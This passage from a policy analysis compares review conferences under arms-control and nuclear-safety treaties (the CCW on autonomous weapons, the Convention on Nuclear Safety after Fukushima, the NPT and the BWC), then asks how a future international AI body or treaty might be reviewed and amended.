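The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Swiss ambassador had chaired the conference, so the ministry had reason to be pleased, but the claim has some merit. From 2024 to 2026 the experts could only collect elements of an instrument. Now they have to write the instrument, in two years instead of three, and give an opinion on whether it should be binding, a question governments had avoided since 2014.

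The wording also does not rule out a treaty. The 2002 mandate that produced Protocol V likewise referred only to "an instrument". The UN often uses "elaborate" to mean drafting a treaty, as the General Assembly did in a 2019 resolution, sponsored by Russia, that started work on what is now the convention against cybercrime.

These precedents are weaker than they look. The cybercrime resolution stated explicitly that the result would be a convention, and the Assembly could vote. In 2002 no major power strongly opposed rules on clearing unexploded shells. But in 2026 two of the largest military powers said they did not want any new legal limits on autonomous weapons, and one of them would not accept the word "negotiate".

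Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got the open-ended process they wanted, with a veto over any later move to binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement". The ICRC said members had missed an opportunity, although it was somewhat encouraged by how many had spoken in support of negotiations.

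The pessimists are probably right that the talks won't produce a binding protocol. The expert group must agree on its report by consensus, and the 2028 meeting that receives it must also decide by consensus. Russia and the United States would therefore both have to change their positions within two years. The drafting is progressing, however, and by 2028 there may be a detailed text on human control, limits on targets and the ability to switch a weapon off. Armies could follow it voluntarily, or other governments could take it to another forum.

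Supporters of a treaty have plenty of numbers to quote, and they measure different things.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| More than 70 | States that by September 2026 considered the experts' text a basis for negotiations |
| 98 | States that supported a binding instrument halfway through the review, by the campaign's count |
| 130 | States worldwide that have at some point backed a new treaty, by the campaign's count |
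| 163 | States that voted in October 2026 for a UN resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations |

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, and Ziegler also reports nearly 100. It is the most useful of the four figures because it concerns binding rules and dates from the conference itself. The CCW has 128 members, so if all 98 states belong to it, they make up 77 per cent, enough to win a vote under the two-thirds rule that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention use. The 163 votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee show broader support for a weaker proposal, because that resolution called for negotiations on an instrument but did not require it to be binding. Five states voted against the resolution (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained, including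 China.

With a majority that large, some people already want to negotiate outside the CCW. Two days before the review opened, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties, Løvold reports. The General Assembly could also start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons. It held consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, which brought in the many countries that do not belong to the CCW.

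Either route would probably produce a treaty faster, but without the United States, Russia or China. 日本時事新聞 argues that such a treaty would put Japan at a disadvantage by limiting its weapons but not its neighbours'. Supporters answer that the Ottawa treaty made landmines disreputable even among some states that never signed it. That effect may be harder to repeat with autonomous weapons. Landmines are easy to recognise, but an autonomous drone may look identical to one steered by a soldier, and a software update can convert one into the other.

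## The Convention on Nuclear Safety after Fukushima: peer review without new obligations

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is the only one of the five treaties that deals with accidents rather than weapons. No government wants its own reactors to melt down, so members have less reason to hide things from each other than they do under a weapons ban. They still disagree about cost and about who should decide how safe a plant has to be. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding rule on reactor design, but in February 2015 members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

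### How members review each other

Governments negotiated the convention after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and it took effect in October 1996. Members must license their nuclear plants, keep the regulator separate from anyone promoting nuclear power, plan for emergencies and assess each plant's safety throughout its life. But the treaty sets out principles, not detailed standards, and leaves responsibility for safety with each state. Its preamble describes it as an "incentive Convention". It provides for no inspections or penalties, and the IAEA acts only as the secretariat. If members disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 requires them only to consult at one of their meetings.

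In the most recent review cycle, governments had to submit national reports by 1 September 2025, according to the IAEA's *Summary Report* (2026). They then had until 15 December to send written questions about each other's reports, and until 16 March 2026 to answer those they received. They met in Vienna for two weeks in April.

During the first week, members split into seven country groups, each mixing states with large, small and no nuclear programmes. Each state was supposed to present its report to its group and take further questions. The group then agreed by consensus on a written review of that state, listing what it did well, the challenges it faced and suggestions for improvement. The state's next report should explain how it responded to those challenges and suggestions. The 2026 groups identified 164 challenges and 57 suggestions. In the second week, all members met to discuss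 common problems and adopt the public summary.

A regulator therefore has to defend its work to other regulators, who know the subject and will ask again three years later, but the convention applies no other pressure.

### From Fukushima to a diplomatic conference

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and more than 160,000 people had to leave their homes. The convention's fifth scheduled review meeting opened on 4 April, too soon to know what had gone wrong, so members agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012.

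By then two governments wanted to amend the treaty, and the IAEA's *Final Summary Report* (2012) reproduces both sets of proposals. Russia had sent its proposals in June 2011, explaining that the accident had revealed deficiencies in the law. It wanted members to reassess existing plants regularly and to design plants for several hazards at once. Switzerland went further in April 2012. Under its plan, outside experts would regularly review every member's regulator and plant operations, and check reactor designs against IAEA requirements. Governments would have to publish their national reports and the questions they received, and the debates on the reports would no longer be confidential.

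Sixty-four of the 75 members attended the extraordinary meeting. They adopted neither set of amendments but revised the guidelines for reports and meetings, which they could do by consensus without ratification. They also encouraged each other to invite international review missions and publish more, and set up a working group to consider amendments. The meeting's summary stated that plants should be designed, built and operated to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid contaminating the surrounding area. It added that regulators should apply the same objectives to existing plants.

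In December 2013 Switzerland submitted a much narrower amendment, which would have added roughly this statement to Article 18, on design and construction. The main change was from "should" to "shall".

The sixth review meeting considered the amendment in spring 2014. Sending it to a diplomatic conference required a two-thirds majority, and abstentions counted as votes, so undecided governments that abstained made the majority harder to reach. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear safety regulator, describes the campaign in *Switzerland achieves majority in favour of improving the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2014). Its director, Hans Wanner, said that all members accepted the lesson behind the proposal but some resisted changing the treaty. The Swiss delegation explained each step of the amendment process to the hesitant governments and won the vote.

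Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and now head of the IAEA, chaired a group that met eight times to prepare the conference. The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2015) records that participants wanted the conference to work by consensus. The treaty allowed 52 of the 77 members to adopt the amendment by vote if consensus failed, but members chose not to vote, so any opponent could block it.

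### Why the amendment failed

*U.S. derails amendment to toughen nuclear safety pact* (Nasralla, 2015) reports that diplomats named the United States and Russia as opponents of the amendment. Some opponents argued that national parliaments would take years to ratify it, when the aim was to improve safety quickly. An American official said that ratification would also have distracted members from getting everyone to take part in the reviews. Some diplomats feared that a stricter treaty would put off governments already reluctant to submit to peer review.

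Wanner thought the resistance was mainly political, because some governments could not have got an amendment ratified at home. Many also feared the cost of upgrading old plants. Bloomberg's *Swiss Abandon Nuclear-Safety Push Amid U.S.-Russian Opposition* notes that more than half of the world's 438 reactors were at least thirty years old, and that by some industry estimates French utilities were spending about four times as much on safety upgrades as American ones. The European Union had adopted its own binding rules on upgrading old reactors in July 2014, and American and Russian officials said imposing them everywhere would be divisive.

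Grossi's group concluded that it could not reach consensus on the amendment, so he drafted a declaration instead. At the one-day conference on 9 February 2015, he warned against a "two tiered" regime in which some members had stricter obligations than others. Members adopted the declaration by consensus. In *Remarks by Ambassador-at-Large Grigory Berdennikov, head of the Russian delegation* (2015), Berdennikov welcomed the survival of the convention's "integrity", although Russia had proposed several amendments of its own four years earlier.

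Switzerland could have insisted on a vote, but Wanner explains in ENSI's *International community adopts Swiss idea for improving nuclear power plant safety* that this would have been counterproductive. The votes in favour would have come from countries with no nuclear plants and from those, mostly in the EU, that already had similar rules. The United States, China and India could have declined to ratify, leaving a large number of reactors outside the new rule. The amendment also would not have taken effect until 58 members had ratified it.

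This is a convincing argument against forcing a vote in 2015. But it also means the states with the most reactors to upgrade could decide whether the rule applied to them. A binding text might still have pressured later governments to join, and it would have given neighbouring countries something firmer to cite than a declaration.

Bloomberg and ENSI differ on how Wanner judged the result. Bloomberg quotes him as saying the goal of improving safety worldwide "wasn't achieved". In ENSI's version, he says the goal would not have been achieved without the major nuclear countries' consent, and he calls the declaration a success. The two quotations probably translate the same sentence, and ENSI is the better source for what its own director meant.

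### What the Vienna Declaration asks

| | Swiss amendment | Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety |
|---|---|---|
| New plants | Design and build them to prevent accidents and avoid releases that cause long-term contamination off site | Design, site and build them to prevent accidents, limit contamination, and avoid early releases or releases large enough to need long-term protective measures |
| Existing plants | The same objectives "shall also be applied" | Assess safety regularly, and make "reasonably practicable or achievable" improvements in good time |
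| Legal force | Binding on members that ratify it | A political commitment, to guide members "as appropriate" |

Wanner pointed out that the declaration is in some ways more exact than the amendment for new plants, because it specifies early releases, which leave no time to evacuate people, and large releases, which keep people away for years.

The declaration is weaker on existing plants, which made up nearly all of the world's reactors. Members need only make improvements that are practicable, and each government decides what that means. Bloomberg reports that the Swiss had wanted operators to install back-up systems to contain contamination after an accident. The convention already required regular safety assessments, and Article 6 required states to urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements" to plants that existed when they joined. So the declaration added little to what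 members already had to do at existing plants.

Its more useful addition was a reporting duty. Members agreed to explain in their national reports how they were applying the principles, starting with the 2017 review meeting, and to list the improvements they planned for existing plants. They also asked the IAEA to consider including the principles in its safety standards. The agency's standards commission later replied that the standards' requirements already reflected them.

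### Whether states apply it

At the 2017 meeting, most members said that their national rules reflected the principles or would do so if they started a nuclear programme. Most members with nuclear plants had no difficulty with the principles, according to the IAEA's *Report of the President of the Review Meeting* (2017). A few reported technical problems in applying them to older reactors and said they lacked guidance.

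Members argued for longer about how much to discuss the declaration at future meetings. Germany wanted to write it into the guidelines for national reports. After three sessions and a proposal for a small working group, members agreed that the declaration's principles should continue to guide their actions and reports.

The IAEA's *Summary Report* (2023) found that all but one of the members operating nuclear plants had reflected the declaration's principles in their national reports, as the declaration asked. The remaining member explained in its presentation how it met the principles. The 2026 summary says only that the reports "confirmed continued alignment" and gives no figures.

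These findings come from governments' own reports, so they show only that governments say they apply the declaration. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, helped prepare the American report, the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Other regulators can question the reports, but the convention does not let them visit a plant to check the answers. The IAEA sends expert missions only to countries that invite them, which Switzerland had hoped to change in 2012.

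It is also hard to tell how many safety upgrades the declaration caused. Grossi told the 2015 conference that since Fukushima, nearly all members with nuclear plants had already reassessed them or promised to. Some of the later reports may therefore describe upgrades that governments would have ordered anyway.

### Who reports and who attends

| Review meeting | Members | Attended | Sent no report | Asked no written questions |
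|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 80 | 77 | 1 | 21 |
| 2023 | 91 | 81 | 8 | 30 |
| 2026 | 98 | 87 | 13 | 33 |

Members cancelled the 2020 meeting because of the Covid-19 pandemic and combined it with the next one, so six years passed between reviews, although the treaty sets a maximum of three.

The share of members that sent no report rose from about 1 per cent in 2017 to 13 per cent in 2026. The rise is less alarming because every member with a nuclear power plant sent a report in 2026, though China's was late. Countries without plants told the 2017 meeting that they had too few qualified staff and that their governments had more urgent uses for the money. Members asked 5,481 written questions in 2026 and received answers to all but 79, mostly on time.

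The quality of participation varies. In 2017 diplomats from Mexico, which has a nuclear plant, presented its report without enough technical support, and some countries gave almost the same presentation as three years before. According to the 2023 summary, some answers had no technical substance. Bangladesh is the most worrying case, because it was building its first nuclear plant. It missed its country group session in 2023, and in 2026 it gave a presentation but did not respond to the written questions it received. Neither year's summary mentions any consequence.

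The war in Ukraine made the public summary harder to write. In 2023 every country group discussed Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant, according to EEAS's *Joint Like-Minded Statement at the Joint Eighth and Ninth Review Meeting* (2023). The consensus summary mentioned the armed conflict but not the plant or Russia's part in it, an omission that the 41 members issuing the statement regretted. The 2026 summary went further in avoiding names. It reported that "one Contracting Party" had lost control of a nuclear installation, and a footnote recorded that members disagreed about reporting on Zaporizhzhia. The UK Government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) said that the occupation stopped Ukraine's authorities from regulating the plant effectively. Members still adopted both summaries, whereas the NPT review conference failed to adopt a final document in 2022 because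 of wording about the same plant.

### Changing practice without changing the treaty

Grossi defended the declaration by saying that negotiators had concentrated on "what was achievable now". The best evidence for this approach is another Swiss demand, made in 2012, that the treaty require members to publish their national reports. Members never adopted that amendment, but from 2017 they had the IAEA post every report online 90 days after the meeting unless the government concerned objected. World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention* reported that all members' reports were then public for the first time.

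Members can add subjects to the reviews in the same way. In April 2026 they identified the use of AI in nuclear safety work as one of five common issues. They noted that many regulators were still developing their approach, and that plant operators must keep the main responsibility for safety, with humans overseeing the technology. The meeting's president recommended that governments cover the subject in their next reports where it applies. The recommendation created no new duty, but regulators can now expect questions about AI before the next meeting, in April 2029.

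Critics argue that the worst nuclear accident since Chernobyl led to no new obligation under the main treaty on nuclear safety. Members had opportunities to add one, since they met in 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2015 and had a clear procedure for amending the text. The changes they accepted were mostly about paperwork. Their decisions in 2026 were again procedural, such as an editorial review of the guidelines and a survey on how well the process works. They also agreed that they need to discuss which types of reactor the convention should cover, now that companies are developing new designs, and asked for time at the 2029 review's organisational meeting to consider how to do so.

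## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The most important conferences held under the five treaties since 1986 compare as follows.

| Conference | Largest output, from 1 (reaffirmation) to 6 (binding change) | Decision rule | Standing body | What remained ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC 1986 | 3: yearly data exchange | Consensus | None | Exchange still running, but fewer than half of members took part |
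| NPT 1990 | None | Consensus | None of its own | Suppliers had adopted an export condition that delegates discussed |
| BWC 1991 | 4: expert group on verification | Consensus | None | The draft protocol that grew out of its work had collapsed; the longer data forms were still in use |
| NPT 1995 | 6: permanent extension | Majority, though nobody called a vote | None of its own | Extension in force; no talks on a cut-off treaty |
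| CCW 1995–96 | 6: laser protocol and stricter mine protocol | Consensus | None | Both in force, but a separate treaty banned mines outright |
| BWC 1996 | 2: reading that the ban covers use | Consensus | None | Still the agreed reading |
| NPT 2000 | 3: thirteen disarmament steps | Consensus | None of its own | Members reaffirmed them, though several were obsolete |
| CCW 2001 | 6: amendment covering civil wars | Consensus | None | In force for states that had ratified it |
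| CWC 2003 | 3: plans on national laws and membership | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote available | OPCW | Nearly all states had joined, but fewer than half of members had complete laws |
| NPT 2005 | None | Consensus | None of its own | Nothing |
| BWC 2006 | 4: support unit | Consensus | None | Unit still at work |
| NPT 2010 | 3: 64-point action plan | Consensus | None of its own | Little progress on the disarmament actions |
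| Nuclear safety 2015 (a diplomatic conference) | 3: Vienna Declaration | Consensus, with a vote available | IAEA as secretariat | Members still reporting on its principles |
| CWC 2018 | None at the review | Consensus, with a two-thirds vote available | OPCW | Too early |
| BWC 2022 | 4: working group | Consensus | None | Too early |
| NPT 2026 | None | Consensus | None of its own | Too early |
| CCW 2026 | 5: mandate to "elaborate" an instrument | Consensus | None | Too early |

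All the binding changes date from 1995 to 2001, when relations among the major powers were unusually good. No scheduled review has adopted a binding change since.

People who follow these conferences tend to explain the record in one of three ways: a fixed date forces governments to agree, reviews only record what the major powers have already settled, or reviews expose quarrels and do harm.

### Whether a fixed date forces agreement

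A deadline did force agreement in 1995, when the NPT's first term was running out and the nuclear powers made concessions to have it extended. *Conference a qualified success*, an article on the 1990 review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the majority vote on extension due in 1995 had already given non-nuclear states new leverage.

An expiry date worked against the states seeking change at the 2026 CCW review. They gave up the word "negotiate" to keep the expert group on autonomous weapons going. In both 2026 and 1995, the governments that most feared a lapse had to offer something to prevent it, although the nuclear powers in 1995 offered mostly promises.

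Nothing lapses if an ordinary NPT review fails. Einhorn (2023), who served in the American delegation at five of these reviews, writes in *The 2020 NPT Review Conference* that the governments under pressure to compromise have found the consequences of failure small and easy to bear. The failures of 2005, 2015, 2022 and 2026 fit his account. The BWC review of 2016 does too, since it achieved little else but members renewed the support unit, which would otherwise have closed.

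A shortage of time can still help a chair get governments to finish a deal they are willing to make, but it rarely makes unwilling governments agree. In *Reflections on Review Conferences*, Bencini, van der Kwast and Zlauvinen (2023) describe the reviews of the BWC, CWC and NPT that they chaired in 2022 and 2023. Bencini found that extra time had not helped with old BWC proposals because the debates kept repeating themselves, so he used the crowded calendar of 2022 to make delegations concentrate on essentials. Van der Kwast had only five days for the CWC review and lost part of that to a vote on who would sit on its steering committee. He set a deadline of Thursday afternoon for agreeing on a text, but it passed without agreement.

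### Whether reviews record what major powers have already settled

Einhorn (2016) argues in *The NPT Review Process* that pressure at a review conference has never made the nuclear powers compromise on core interests. When a conference met other states' demands on disarmament, he says, the nuclear powers had already decided that those demands suited them.

Several cases support his view. Russia and the United States had signed New START before the 2010 NPT review, and the United States changed its policy on blinding lasers a few weeks before the CCW banned them. Bencini also mentions that important states had changed their positions on key issues before the BWC agreed on its working group in 2022. Refusals by major powers were just as decisive, blocking the BWC inspection protocol in 2001 and the Swiss amendment on nuclear safety in 2015.

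Scholars disagree about how far this explains 1995. *A subtle call to greatness* argues that the United States, then the only superpower, outmanoeuvred a large majority of states to make the NPT permanent. The United States sent 58 delegates, compared with 25 ten years earlier. Onderco objects in *Networked Nonproliferation* that the United States could never have coerced all the opponents. The concessions support Onderco, since a government that could dictate the result would have had little reason to sponsor a resolution on the Middle East to win over the Arab states.

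Smaller states have sometimes prevailed over a major power. In 2011, about fifty governments in the CCW rejected an American-backed draft on cluster munitions, and in June 2018 CWC members outvoted Russia on identifying the users of chemical weapons.

The 2000 NPT review is harder to classify. The nuclear powers accepted the thirteen steps only in the last days, after direct talks with the New Agenda Coalition, so the conference seems to have changed their position. But UNIDIR notes that several had disavowed the steps by the 2005 review. Einhorn explains that the United States regards such commitments as sincere when made but open to change under a new government or in new circumstances. Many other members regard them as lasting. A conference may therefore push major powers beyond their settled policy, but they can later return to it with few consequences.

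Ankit Panda, a contributor to *What Did the NPT Review Conference Achieve?* (Panda, Reif and colleagues, 2026), blames the three failed NPT reviews since 2015 mainly on discord among the nuclear-weapon states. That is probably right, but relations among the major powers have not always determined whether a review succeeds. NPT members adopted a final document at two of their four reviews during the Cold War and, when relations were better, at two of the next four. BWC members reached agreement in December 2022, less than four months after Russia had blocked the NPT's text over the war in Ukraine.

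### Whether reviews do harm

Some reviews have made relations worse. Members argued in 2005 over the thirteen steps they had agreed in 2000, and the European Leadership Network, a think tank, reported that many governments left the 2015 review more frustrated than when they arrived. Its later commentary *The NPT after New York* finds signs of disengagement in 2026, when delegations were smaller than usual and only four countries sent a minister to speak.

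Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, found little evidence that nuclear and non-nuclear states were moving apart in their statements at NPT reviews, which suggests that the reviews were not driving them apart. They used Wordfish, a statistical method that places texts on a scale according to the words they use, in this case from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament. Their study predates the failures of 2022 and 2026, though, and a speech may not reveal how willing a government is to compromise.

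Smetana and O'Mahoney (2021), in *NPT as an antifragile system*, argue that some shocks strengthen a treaty. They borrow "antifragile" from the writer Nassim Taleb, who uses it for things that improve under stress, as muscles do. When a state breaks a rule, the others can condemn it together, clarify what the rule means and add new ones. Smetana and O'Mahoney find this pattern after India's nuclear test in 1974 and after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in the 1990s. They would count a shock as damaging if members then settled for less ambitious goals or began to leave.

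Their argument applies better to the NPT as a whole than to its reviews. The IAEA's Board, rather than a review conference, wrote the new inspection rules after Iraq, and a conference that decides by consensus will struggle to condemn a state that attends it. The Hudson Institute points out that the 2010 text condemned North Korea's nuclear tests but did not name Iran. Iran had a delegation there to object, and North Korea did not. Smetana and O'Mahoney also accept that shocks help a system only if it has time to recover between them, which makes their argument less reassuring after three failed reviews in a row.

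When a review stalls, governments often take the issue to another forum. In *When the cornerstone cracks*, Wunderlich and Bandarra (2026) describe how they turned from the NPT to the UN conference on a Middle East zone and the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Governments also went outside the CCW to ban landmines and cluster munitions. Wunderlich and Bandarra do not think this is necessarily bad, because one forum can make up for deadlock in another, but they worry that the NPT's reviews will matter less and that the rules will become less coherent. So far the reviews have weakened more than the treaties. North Korea is the only state to have left the NPT, and the CWC lost no members over its votes on Syria.

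### Why consensus breaks so easily

Suppose that each of 190 states has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a text, and that each decides independently. The text passes only if all 190 stay silent:

0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15

So if each state had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the text would pass only about 15 per cent of the time. For it to have an even chance of passing, each state's chance of objecting would have to be below 0.4 per cent.

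Governments read the same draft, react to the same wars and coordinate with allies, so their objections tend to cluster, with several at one conference and none at the next. For a given average risk of objection, this makes agreement more likely than the simple calculation suggests, because that calculation assumes governments decide independently. If all 190 states always acted as one, the text would pass 99 per cent of the time.

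In a less extreme and more realistic example, nine conferences in ten are calm, and each state has a 0.1 per cent chance of objecting. The tenth is tense, and the chance rises to 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the text now passes about 74 per cent of the time, with practically no chance at the tense conference. If tension lasts for years, failures will come in runs, as they have at the NPT since 2015.

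The risk of an objection also varies widely between states. If ten states each had a 19 per cent chance of objecting and the other 180 never objected, the average would again be 1 per cent, but the text would pass only 12 per cent of the time. The number of governments with a strong reason to object therefore matters more than the total number of members.

States that object to a text also watch what other objectors do. According to VCDNP's *Tenth NPT Review Conference*, Russia had probably concluded early in 2022 that it could not accept the wording on Ukraine, but it waited to see whether other disputes would block the text first. By waiting, a government can avoid blame if another objects first. The number of states that openly block texts is therefore a poor guide to how many would have blocked them if no one else had.

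Two habits make agreement more likely. UNIDIR's *Breaking the Ice in the Conference on Disarmament* (2023) observes that a state normally uses its veto with care, because others could later veto its own proposals. Presidents also remove passages that might provoke an objection, which leaves less in the text. Viet did this in 2026 with the passage on human control of nuclear weapons.

DIPublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* shows that diplomats have never settled on a definition of consensus, so members could relax the rule without switching to voting. UNIDIR suggests treating consensus as general agreement, reached after a serious effort to meet the minority's objections. But states that value their veto would have to accept the new meaning. Voting is also unpopular. Van der Kwast found that every delegation he consulted before the 2023 CWC review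 opposed a vote on its outcome, even though the treaty allows one. Zlauvinen, who presided over the NPT review in 2022, thinks members should decide before a conference whether they are prepared to vote at it.

### Saving an agreement by dropping the review

Members have repeatedly reached agreement by giving up the review itself, as they did at the NPT in 1995 and partly in 2010, at the BWC in 2002 and at the CCW in 2026.

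The same thing happened at the BWC review conference in 2022. Bencini recounts that delegations came very close to agreeing on an assessment of every article, but could not reconcile their views on Articles V and VI, which Russia had just used against the United States and Ukraine, so he dropped the entire assessment to save the decisions about the future.

Delegations find it harder to agree on the past than on plans for the future, because an honest account of the past usually blames some government, which can object, while a plan need not blame anyone. At the 2023 CWC review conference, delegations treated nothing as final until everything was agreed, so the dispute over Syria also kept them from adopting the points they had already settled.

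Before the 2026 NPT review, BASIC urged members to consider splitting the outcome, for example into a short declaration and separate decisions. But splitting a package also requires consensus, as the United States found on the last evening, and some governments prefer to keep it whole because that gives them leverage.

### What went with growth

The leverage that non-nuclear states had in 1995 came from a clause that worked only once. Other conditions have accompanied growth more often.

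**A text prepared by experts** helped in several cases. Specialists drew up the BWC's data forms in 1987, and a CCW expert group did the preparatory work for the protocol on explosive remnants of war. The NPT's preparatory committees have never given a review conference such a text. In 2025 delegates came close to agreeing on how the nuclear powers should report, but Arms Control Association's *Waiting for Godot at the 2026 NPT Review Conference* says that China's opposition largely prevented agreement.

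Yet some of the best-prepared texts failed, including the BWC protocol in 2001 and the draft for the CWC review in 2023. A government may not want a measure even when experts have shown that it is workable.

New measures were adopted mainly when they **required little of the major powers**, and this condition has the fewest exceptions. Data forms, a three-person office and a ban on a laser that no army relied on all met it. Reviews did not deliver inspections of biological laboratories, a cut-off treaty or costly upgrades to old reactors, which would have required much more. The main exceptions, the IAEA's stricter inspections after Iraq and the CWC's investigation team, arose outside scheduled reviews.

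**A body able to carry out decisions** mattered whenever a decision required continuing work. Einhorn observes that reviews do not implement their own recommendations. They depend on organisations such as the IAEA, groups of exporting countries, or national governments, which act when their own circumstances allow. The CWC's reviews could hand such work to the OPCW, while BWC and NPT members had no comparable staff. But the NPT's extension and the interpretation that the BWC's ban covers the use of biological weapons required no such body, because both were complete once members had adopted them.

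### What lasted and what members only announced

The outputs that lasted either took full effect at once or became routine. The extension of the NPT and the BWC's additional understandings needed no further decision. The CCW's protocols needed ratification, but then bound the states that accepted them. Data returns and nuclear safety reports survived because officials have to prepare them on a regular schedule, although many governments neglected the data returns for decades. The BWC's support unit lasted because it was cheap enough to renew.

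Other outputs depended on later decisions that the conference could not control. The Middle East conference planned for 2012 needed Israel to take part, the cut-off treaty needed the Conference on Disarmament to start work, and the thirteen steps needed future American and Russian governments to keep the policies of 2000.

Neither a measure's survival nor a missed deadline shows whether it was useful. Few governments read the BWC's data returns even after forty years, and the CWC's plan on national laws missed its deadline but probably did some good later.

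### How to measure success

Journalists and diplomats usually call a review a success if it adopts a final document, but counts based on this test differ. The Peace and Health Blog's *Failure Not an Option* (2026) counts five failures among the first ten NPT reviews, leaving out 1995. United Nations University's *Why NPT Review Conference Outcome Matters* counts 1995 as a failure because members adopted no final declaration.

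Einhorn thinks an adopted document proves little. Delegations often reach agreement by choosing words that hide their differences or by accepting passages they intend to ignore. He gives the example of the statement in 2000 that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which is almost true by definition. He would replace the consensus document with a report that states disagreements openly and lists the supporters of each proposal. No state could then remove an idea simply by objecting to it.

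Dhanapala, who presided over the 1995 conference, rejected this. In *Who is Afraid of Consensus?* (2016), he argues that a conference which restates differences without trying to resolve them harms peace and security. The Luxembourg Forum's *The Postponed 2020 NPT Review Conference* also argues that success ultimately depends on an agreed document, because without one, members would be left with a jumble of separate commitments.

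Dhanapala's own conference supports part of his case, because he sought wide agreement on the extension when a bare majority would have been enough. But it also shows that members can do without a comprehensive document.

Van der Kwast, who had an obvious interest in defending the failed CWC review of 2023 as its president, argues that it was still useful because it identified common ground for later meetings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NPT RevCon Ends in Failure* gives little weight to such claims about the 2022 NPT review, and treats the lack of a document as a sign of real strain among the major powers. That is a fair reading of a failure, but adopting a document does not prove that a regime is healthy, as the fate of the thirteen steps shows.

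A better test is whether the conference changed what governments were doing ten years later. By that standard, the BWC review of 2006, which created a small office, achieved more than the NPT review of 2000, which promised a great deal. But it is hard to establish what caused a change. Einhorn credits the failed NPT review of 1990 with ideas that led to the IAEA's additional protocol and the Convention on Nuclear Safety, but Iraq's secret programme and the Chernobyl disaster are more obvious causes. The origin of the suppliers' export rule of 1992 is also unclear. Einhorn's 2016 article traces it to the document adopted in 1985 and his later paper to a committee's call in 1990, at a conference that adopted nothing, though both may have helped.

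## Would scheduled reviews let an AI body grow

No AI treaty has held a review conference yet, and most proposals for an international AI body have not been implemented. The proposals still show what kind of review people have in mind and how it might handle a serious incident or several years of technical progress.

*International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023) collects 49 proposals for new AI institutions. It leaves for later research two questions that affect how an institution could grow: whether members should decide by consensus or simple majority, and what rules should govern changes to its mandate as AI develops.

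### What existing AI agreements and drafts provide for

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The preamble describes the convention as a framework that "may be supplemented by further instruments" on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024). The parties are to consult each other periodically in a Conference of the Parties, which can consider amendments or additions and recommend how to interpret the convention. But the convention doesn't set an interval between meetings. The Council of Europe's Secretary General convenes the conference when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council's Committee of Ministers requests it. Amendments take effect only after every party has accepted them.

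In October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union that May, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. To take effect, it needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on unreleased systems, and governments need not apply it to work that protects their national security. It would cover a company's internal test of a new model only if the test could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

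In 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, according to United Nations in India, and reports every year. The dialogue is open to all governments and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. A month earlier the panel had warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Neither body can make rules. The closest thing they have to a review conference is the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for both bodies. That review is due in the session that opens in September 2027.

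UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants governments to move faster than that. At the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he urged them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

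A year is very little time to negotiate an AI framework. The landmine ban took fourteen months from Canada's invitation to the signing ceremony, and it went that fast partly because the United States, Russia and China stayed out. A framework that included the leading AI powers and was ready by November 2027 would probably contain little, so its effect would depend heavily on how members could add to it later.

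Researchers have proposed treaties with more substance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would limit the computing power used to train a model. Developers could exceed the limit only under strict oversight. A network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of the model and of the company's security and management. The network could halt development if the risks were unacceptable.

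Such a limit has to change as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Miotti and Wasil proposed that members meet at least once a year to review the limit, according to a survey of earlier proposals by Scholefield and colleagues. Heim and Koessler would revise limits as often as every couple of months. Domestic lawmakers have tended to give this job to officials. The EU's AI Act leaves it to the AI Office, and a 2023 American executive order, since revoked, left it to the Secretary of Commerce.

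### A draft treaty with four ways to change

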